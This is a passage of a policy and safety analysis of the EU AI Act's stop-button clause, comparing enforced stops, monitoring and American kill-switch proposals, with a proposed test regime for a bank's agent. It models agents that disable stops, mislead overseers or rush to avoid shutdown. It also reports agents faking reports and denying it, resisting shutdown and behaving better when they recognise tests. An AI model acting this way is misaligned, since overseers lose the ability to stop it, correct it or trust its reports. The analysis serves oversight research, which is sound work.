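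This reading also covers interference with the overseer's decision. Under point (a) of Article 14(4), overseers must be able to monitor the system to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Under Recital 73, the system should also include mechanisms that inform overseers, as appropriate, so that they can decide whether, when and how to intervene. An agent that hides problems from its overseer undermines both the monitoring and the decision, even if its stop button works.

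The omission still matters, because a provider will look for the faults it has been trained to expect. Engineers know about broken cables, but nothing in the clause prompts them to consider whether the system might write a misleading report to avoid a halt. Other rules do name this kind of behaviour. According to Perez, laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report cases in which a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, though neither law gives anyone the power to halt the model.

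The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models also names the problem, but it is addressed to a different group of companies. It lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and its definition includes people losing the ability to shut a model down reliably. The possible causes include deception and "resistance to goal modification". A company that signs the Code commits to withholding, restricting or withdrawing a model if the systemic risks are not acceptable.

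The EU's approach can be read as leaving the incentive to model developers and the button to the providers of high-risk systems. That division would be reasonable if developers were sure to deal with the incentive, but the Code is voluntary, and each signatory decides for itself whether the risks from its model are acceptable. A judgement that a model poses no unacceptable systemic risk also falls far short of showing that an agent built on it will let a loan officer interrupt it.

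In 2025, Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who does independent legal research for AI safety projects, asked Thornley what he thought of the EU's "shutdown button" after his years of work on the shutdown problem, and whether British regulation could avoid such a rule. He replied that Article 14 "seems like a good provision to me!" and asked why British regulators would want to avoid it. The exchange took place on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, and appears in *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, a list of what Thornley has posted there under his initials.

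Hernandez then realised that she had linked to a summary. She quoted the wording of point (e) and added that the recitals give no technical detail on how the button should work. Thornley replied, "I agree it could be more specific." His earlier praise was therefore for Article 14 in general. In these two short forum comments, he took no position on whether the clause presupposes a solution. But the comments fit his research, in which he assumes that an agent already has a button and studies how the agent will respond to it.

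To improve the requirement, Hernandez suggested that policymakers either find a way to make it enforceable, which she thought would be hard, or make companies that develop and deploy high-risk systems fund enough research on the problem. She believed it was too late to make the provision itself more specific, but that later guidance could still clarify it. She slightly understated what the recitals offer, since the phrase about constraints the system cannot override does exclude some designs. Her second suggestion would make companies work on the incentive problem directly, which the stop clause doesn't require even on the outcome reading.

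### Where an enforced stop moves the problem

A defender of the clause might reply that the provider should install an enforced stop and ignore the agent's reasons, but an agent that can influence its own button could still gain by making a press less likely. In the earlier example, shutdown was worth 0 and there was an even chance of a press, so work worth 10 had an expected utility of 5. A manipulative action lowered the work's value to 9 but made a press less likely, which raised the expected utility to 8.1.

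Soares and colleagues use "the manipulative action" to mean either deceiving the programmers or physically preventing them from pressing the button. Better engineering can prevent physical interference, such as locking the door to the control room. But an enforced stop makes no difference to deception, because they already assume in their calculation that every press works.

Suppose the agent in the example has two more actions. It can try to disable the stop button, which takes some effort and leaves the work worth 9. Or it can rush the job, which leaves the work worth 7 but gives the agent a 95 percent chance of finishing before anyone presses the stop button. The table gives the expected utility of each action as the provider adds safeguards.

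| Agent's action | Stop the agent can disable | Enforced stop | Enforced stop and independent records | The same, plus approval before each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the stop alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try to disable the stop | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Mislead the overseer | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rush the job | 6.65 | 6.65 | 6.65 | 3.5 |

The agent disables the stop if it can, and misleads the overseer if the stop is enforced. The provider could then let the overseer read the program's execution log, so that a misleading report no longer affects whether the overseer is likely to press the button. The agent's best option is then to rush. Leaving the stop alone becomes its best option only when it also needs approval before each step.

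Persuasion and concealment are more than theoretical possibilities. Perez describes a case study in which AI agents managing finances and facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when questioned. Independent records are therefore useful only if the agent cannot edit them. In other exercises, models undermined the people who were supposed to catch them, partly because those people had become inattentive and trusting. An agent may also act before anyone can press the stop button. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

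In the last column of the table, the agent behaves as its overseer would want, but it still has the same reason to avoid a press. It would get 10 if nobody could stop it and expects only 5 as things are, so any new way to rule out a press is attractive if it loses the agent less than 5. An agent with the utility indifference correction would reject any method whose only advantage was making a press less likely, including methods nobody has thought of yet, but it would not keep the button in working order.

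In another of his comments as EJT, Thornley argued that agents with the preferences he wants to train would be easier to catch. They would not make sacrifices to manipulate people subtly, so people could notice their crude attempts and shut them down. Max Harms, another commenter, doubted that crude manipulation always requires less sacrifice. He wrote that someone trying to gain control of a company would probably end up being subtle and patient without ever thinking about the danger of being killed.

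### The case for and against relying on enforced stops

Soares and colleagues would object to the safeguards in the table because the agent would still look for a way round them. They warn against a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". Their point is that designers who build a machine that searches for actions that would harm them have already made a mistake, even if they expect the search to fail. The agent in the example performs such a search whenever it compares the four actions.

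Nobody can yet reliably build an AI system that never has an incentive to resist shutdown. Even language models trained to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time often made sacrifices to postpone shutdown. But an enforced stop is available today, and an engineer can check a program's permissions without understanding the model's goals. The stop also works when the agent has no reason to resist but misreads the order, chooses the wrong command or sends an empty reply, which are common failures in current models.

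An enforced stop doesn't always need an overseer's decision either. Perez points out that a machine can halt first and call a person afterwards. He cites a study of agents that drift away from their task one reasonable-looking step at a time, in which a simple monitor detected 94.7 percent of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An agent cannot talk such a monitor out of halting it, as it might a human overseer such as a loan officer. But the study was about drift, and an agent with a reason to avoid the monitor might learn which patterns trigger it.

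Some researchers would go further and build the stop into the processors. Their chips would keep running only as long as somebody regularly renewed an authorisation, so the system would halt if nobody acted. This would help with inattentive overseers but do less about persuasion, because an agent with a reason to continue would also have a reason to make sure that the renewals kept coming. As Perez notes, how well the scheme works depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

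The case for enforced stops weakens as agents become more capable and better at finding flaws in the stops. Perez adds that a more capable system may be better at predicting which evasion attempts people would notice, and may make only those it expects them to miss. A provider that has recorded no attempts would then have learned little about whether its agent has a reason to evade the stop.

On balance, an enforced stop is the right minimum for an agent in a high-risk use. The warning from Soares and colleagues is a reason not to treat the stop as sufficient, but it is still needed because an agent with a reason to resist is more dangerous if it also has the means. Article 14 allows providers to install the stop and keep working on the agent's motives.

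### Verdicts for the two cases

Whether the clause addresses the incentive problem depends on the system, the kind of stop and the reading of the clause.

| System and stop | Device reading | Outcome reading |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model, any working stop | Complies; no incentive to address | Complies; no incentive to address |
| Software agent, cooperative stop | Complies, but presupposes that the agent has no reason to refuse | Complies only if the provider can show that the agent will obey |
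| Software agent, enforced stop | Complies, but presupposes that the agent cannot reach the stop or sway the overseer | Complies if the agent cannot reach the stop and the overseer has independent evidence |

The argument's conclusion is true of the credit-scoring model, since compliance does assume that the model will not interfere with a stop. This is harmless because the assumption is correct. The difference between cooperative and enforced stops hardly arises, because the bank's software halts the model by no longer sending it applications, and the model takes no part in this.

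For a software agent with only a cooperative stop, such as a chat command, the clause does presuppose a solution on the device reading. The provider can point to a stop procedure, but it works only if the agent complies. On the outcome reading, the clause requires a solution instead of presupposing one, but the provider probably can't deliver it. Clear instructions help a great deal, yet an instruction is, as Perez puts it, "only another consideration the model weighs". A bank would also struggle to judge the agent from public information. Perez cites a review of thirty deployed agents that found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them.

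For the agent, an enforced stop changes the answer to the second of the three questions about a stop, whether the order takes effect. The clause can then rely on the agent having no access to the stop, which the provider can arrange and an outsider can inspect, rather than on an assumption about what the agent values. On the outcome reading, the provider must arrange this, so the clause does address this part of the problem.

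The verdict is less favourable on whether anyone orders a stop in time. A provider that supplies an enforced stop but lets the agent write the only progress reports relies on the agent's honesty, much as the provider of a cooperative stop relies on its obedience. To satisfy the outcome reading, the provider would have to give the overseer records that the agent can't alter and a chance to reject irreversible steps before the agent takes them. An agent supplied with these safeguards could comply with the clause and still have a reason to avoid being stopped.

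## How a stop requirement could test for resistance

If the stop clause requires a stop that works even when an agent interferes, the provider of the bank's agent will have to check that its stop does. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of systems for the listed uses assess their own compliance, with an exception for some biometric systems. No outside body has to test the stop button on the bank's agent before the agent goes on sale. The provider examines its quality management, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that the design process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

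### Standards, guidelines and the Code of Practice

Once the Commission has listed a European harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standard on human oversight could therefore determine in practice what counts as a working stop. In 2025, Langer and colleagues reported that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing a trustworthiness framework and that an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, was a committee draft. Under the July 2026 amendment, providers of systems for the listed uses will not need such standards until December 2027.

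The Commission's guidance on essential services, which covers credit scoring, helps a bank decide whether its system is high-risk, not whether the system's stop works. Article 96 also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements, including Article 14, and a test for resistance would fit in those guidelines.

Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. Their sample checklist includes a stop button that allows the overseer to intervene. A provider could tick that item even for an agent that can delete its own stop script. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed faults and intervened. Experiments are expensive, a reliable answer may take several studies, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues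 suggest adding an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. On that principle, a checklist might be enough for the bank's credit-scoring model, which cannot interfere with a stop, but not for the agent.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to addressing the problem. Its signatories have to evaluate their models for the systemic risks it lists, including loss of control, which covers losing the ability to shut a model down reliably. But they evaluate the model, not the agent that a provider builds on it, and the stop script, the permissions and the loan officer's screen are all part of the agent. A regulator who sees a good result for the model would learn little about whether the bank can stop the agent.

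### Verification in American proposals

Lawmakers in California and Washington have proposed rules for stopping the most capable models, and some proposals address resistance or outside verification. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). One draft would also have required a yearly audit by an outside auditor from 2026, according to a California Legislature summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

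Newsom returned to the idea two years later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, asked a state agency for recommendations on a "kill switch" for frontier models but did not require developers to build one. An independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis" that the switch worked.

The agency published its recommendations in November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic newspaper report, describes regular independent tests to make sure that advanced models cannot resist shutdown or copy their components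 to other servers. Such a rule would require inspectors to look for resistance, which Article 14 does not do.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding and that the state currently has no power to order such a shutdown. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

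Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them, according to CalMatters. The recommendations therefore suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies. The same concern applies more strongly in the EU, where the provider of the bank's agent assesses itself.

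In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that explicitly mentions resistance. In the sponsor's draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires companies to report "covered incidents" within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Nobody has to prove why the system interfered, which is sensible because it is hard to tell whether a system had an incentive to resist or misunderstood the instruction. Concealed intentions would be much harder to establish than interference.

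The Homeland Security secretary could respond to an incident by ordering a shutdown or a milder measure. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own, so the company would carry out the order. The company would then have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would have to verify this through an audit, operational data or an inspection. Violations connected with an order could carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

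The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, but it requires an audit only after an order. It also excludes anything that happens during structured testing from the incidents companies must report. A company that discovered in its laboratory that a model disables its own shutdown would not have to report it. This exclusion leaves out the earliest evidence of resistance, though companies might test less if every bad result went to the government.

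The exclusion would also make it harder to classify an incident like the July breakout at OpenAI, which began in an internal test and ended in another firm's systems. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breakout, so its drafters probably did not have that case in mind.

The bill would not apply to most providers of agents for banks, because it covers only companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It had not passed by late November 2026, and Lieu wanted Congress to adopt it before the newly elected members took their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

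### Perez's case for several stopping points

In the October 2026 version of his paper, Perez surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding duties on stopping AI in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. A bank would be in a similar position if it could halt its agent only by cutting off every other service on the same model, and its overseers might hesitate to press the stop button.

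In Perez's incident study, two language models from different laboratories applied rules he had fixed in advance and found no stop in about 80 percent of 1,213 cases. Where someone could in principle have stopped the system, cases involving agents or physical harm mostly lacked a technical means of doing so. In cases of harm to information, the economy or society, the gap was mostly in law or institutions. The result for agents supports testing the stop itself in those systems. However, the study probably overstates how rarely people stop faulty systems, because faults caught early are less likely to become reported incidents, and a missing stop is different from a stop that the system defeats.

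His main proposal is a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at each point where someone can halt it. He would also create emergency powers to order infrastructure-level halts, and give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need. Because he regards failure as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, he also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

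The benefit of several stopping points depends on whether they fail independently. If two independent stops each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. But if the same password disables both, the second adds almost nothing against an agent that has stolen it. A test should therefore cover the stops together as well as one by one. More stopping points also create more ways to halt the system by accident or with a forged order.

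### A possible check for the bank's agent

Suppose a provider wants to sell banks an agent that collects applicants' records and scores them. A regulator could ask for evidence about the enforced stop, the agent's response to genuine stop orders, and the people who will oversee the agent. The procedure below is one way to produce that evidence. The figures for its time limit and results are invented.

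Testers can check an enforced stop without relying on the model's behaviour. They take the model's place and send the program the commands that a resisting agent might produce. They try to delete the stop script, start a second process, schedule a task for the next day, hand the job to another agent and log in with a different password. Then they press the button and watch the bank's databases and network traffic, ignoring the agent's own reports. Any activity after ten seconds counts as a failure.

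The testers repeat this at each stopping point with the others switched off, so that a working stop cannot hide a broken one. They also press the button partway through operations, such as after the agent has copied a batch of records but before it has deleted the originals. If records are missing or duplicated afterwards and staff cannot repair them using the provider's log, the system has not reached a safe state.

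**Genuine orders.** The agent's response to signed stop requests matters even when an enforced stop is available, because an agent that obeys will usually leave less to clean up. Testers could apply Biyani and colleagues' method to recordings of this agent doing bank work. They would insert requests at different points and vary the wording, because no single wording caused the most failures in all three of the original task collections.

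The testers should score what the agent does after a stop request. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, fewer than a third of the non-compliant responses formally postponed or refused the shutdown. Most issued another command for the task. Empty and malformed replies should also count as failures. The testers should include some forged requests, because an agent that stops for anybody would get a perfect score on genuine ones.

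Suppose the agent obeys all 3,000 requests, 60 in each of 50 recorded jobs. If every request is an independent trial, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. But requests within a job have a lot in common. If failure depends entirely on the job, the testers have only 50 independent observations, and up to about 6 percent of jobs could still produce failures. They would learn more from testing more jobs than from making more requests in the same ones.

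None of this detects an agent that prevents the stop request from being made. To detect one, testers could plant an error in each of 400 live jobs and compare the agent's progress reports with an independent log. The instructions would mention an overseer who can only watch the agent in half of the jobs, and one who can also stop it in the other half. If 8 of 200 reports omit the error in the first group and 22 of 200 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be chance. It would suggest that the prospect of a stop affects what the agent tells its overseer.

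**The overseer.** Loan officers would supervise the agent for a whole shift, through the screen they will use at work, while testers introduce faults without warning. The testers should report false alarms and how long each officer took, because a correct decision may come after the money has moved. In the earlier example, the overseer and the stop together had to halt at least 56 percent of bad runs for the system to be worth using. If the officers catch 30 of 40 planted faults, or 75 percent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 86 percent. The low end of that range would be just enough if the stop never failed.

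The provider can run such a trial with volunteers before the sale, but it cannot vouch for the staff of every bank that buys the agent, so each bank would have to repeat at least part of the trial with its own officers. Faults are also far more frequent in the trial than in a normal week, so the officers will probably be less alert afterwards than during it.

### What passing would not show

A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Suppose an agent resists 5 percent of stop requests when it believes the situation is real and none when it recognises a test. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its results would look like this:

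| Share of tests the agent recognises | Resistance measured in the test | Resistance in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 5% |

A regulator who allowed a failure rate of up to 1 percent would approve the agent in the last two rows. Recordings of real work make a test harder to recognise, but the testers cannot be sure how often the agent still recognises it. This problem affects the check of the enforced stop less, because people supply the hostile commands. However, a capable agent may get around the stop in a way the testers didn't think of.

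Even if the agent behaved naturally in the test, its behaviour would not reveal its incentives. It may obey because it has no reason to resist, because it expects resistance to fail, or because the job in the test didn't matter enough to it to resist. The comparison of progress reports gives some evidence about incentives, but only for one kind of interference in one kind of work. Asking the agent why it obeyed isn't conclusive either, since its stated reason may not be the real one.

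Records from real use would help, because the stops would be real. It takes about 300 interruptions without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A bank that interrupts its agent once a week would need almost six years to collect that many, and the provider would probably have replaced the model long before then. A hundred such banks would together collect them in three weeks. Article 72 already requires the provider to monitor its system after the sale, so the provider could gather these records from its customers and start a new count whenever it changes the model.
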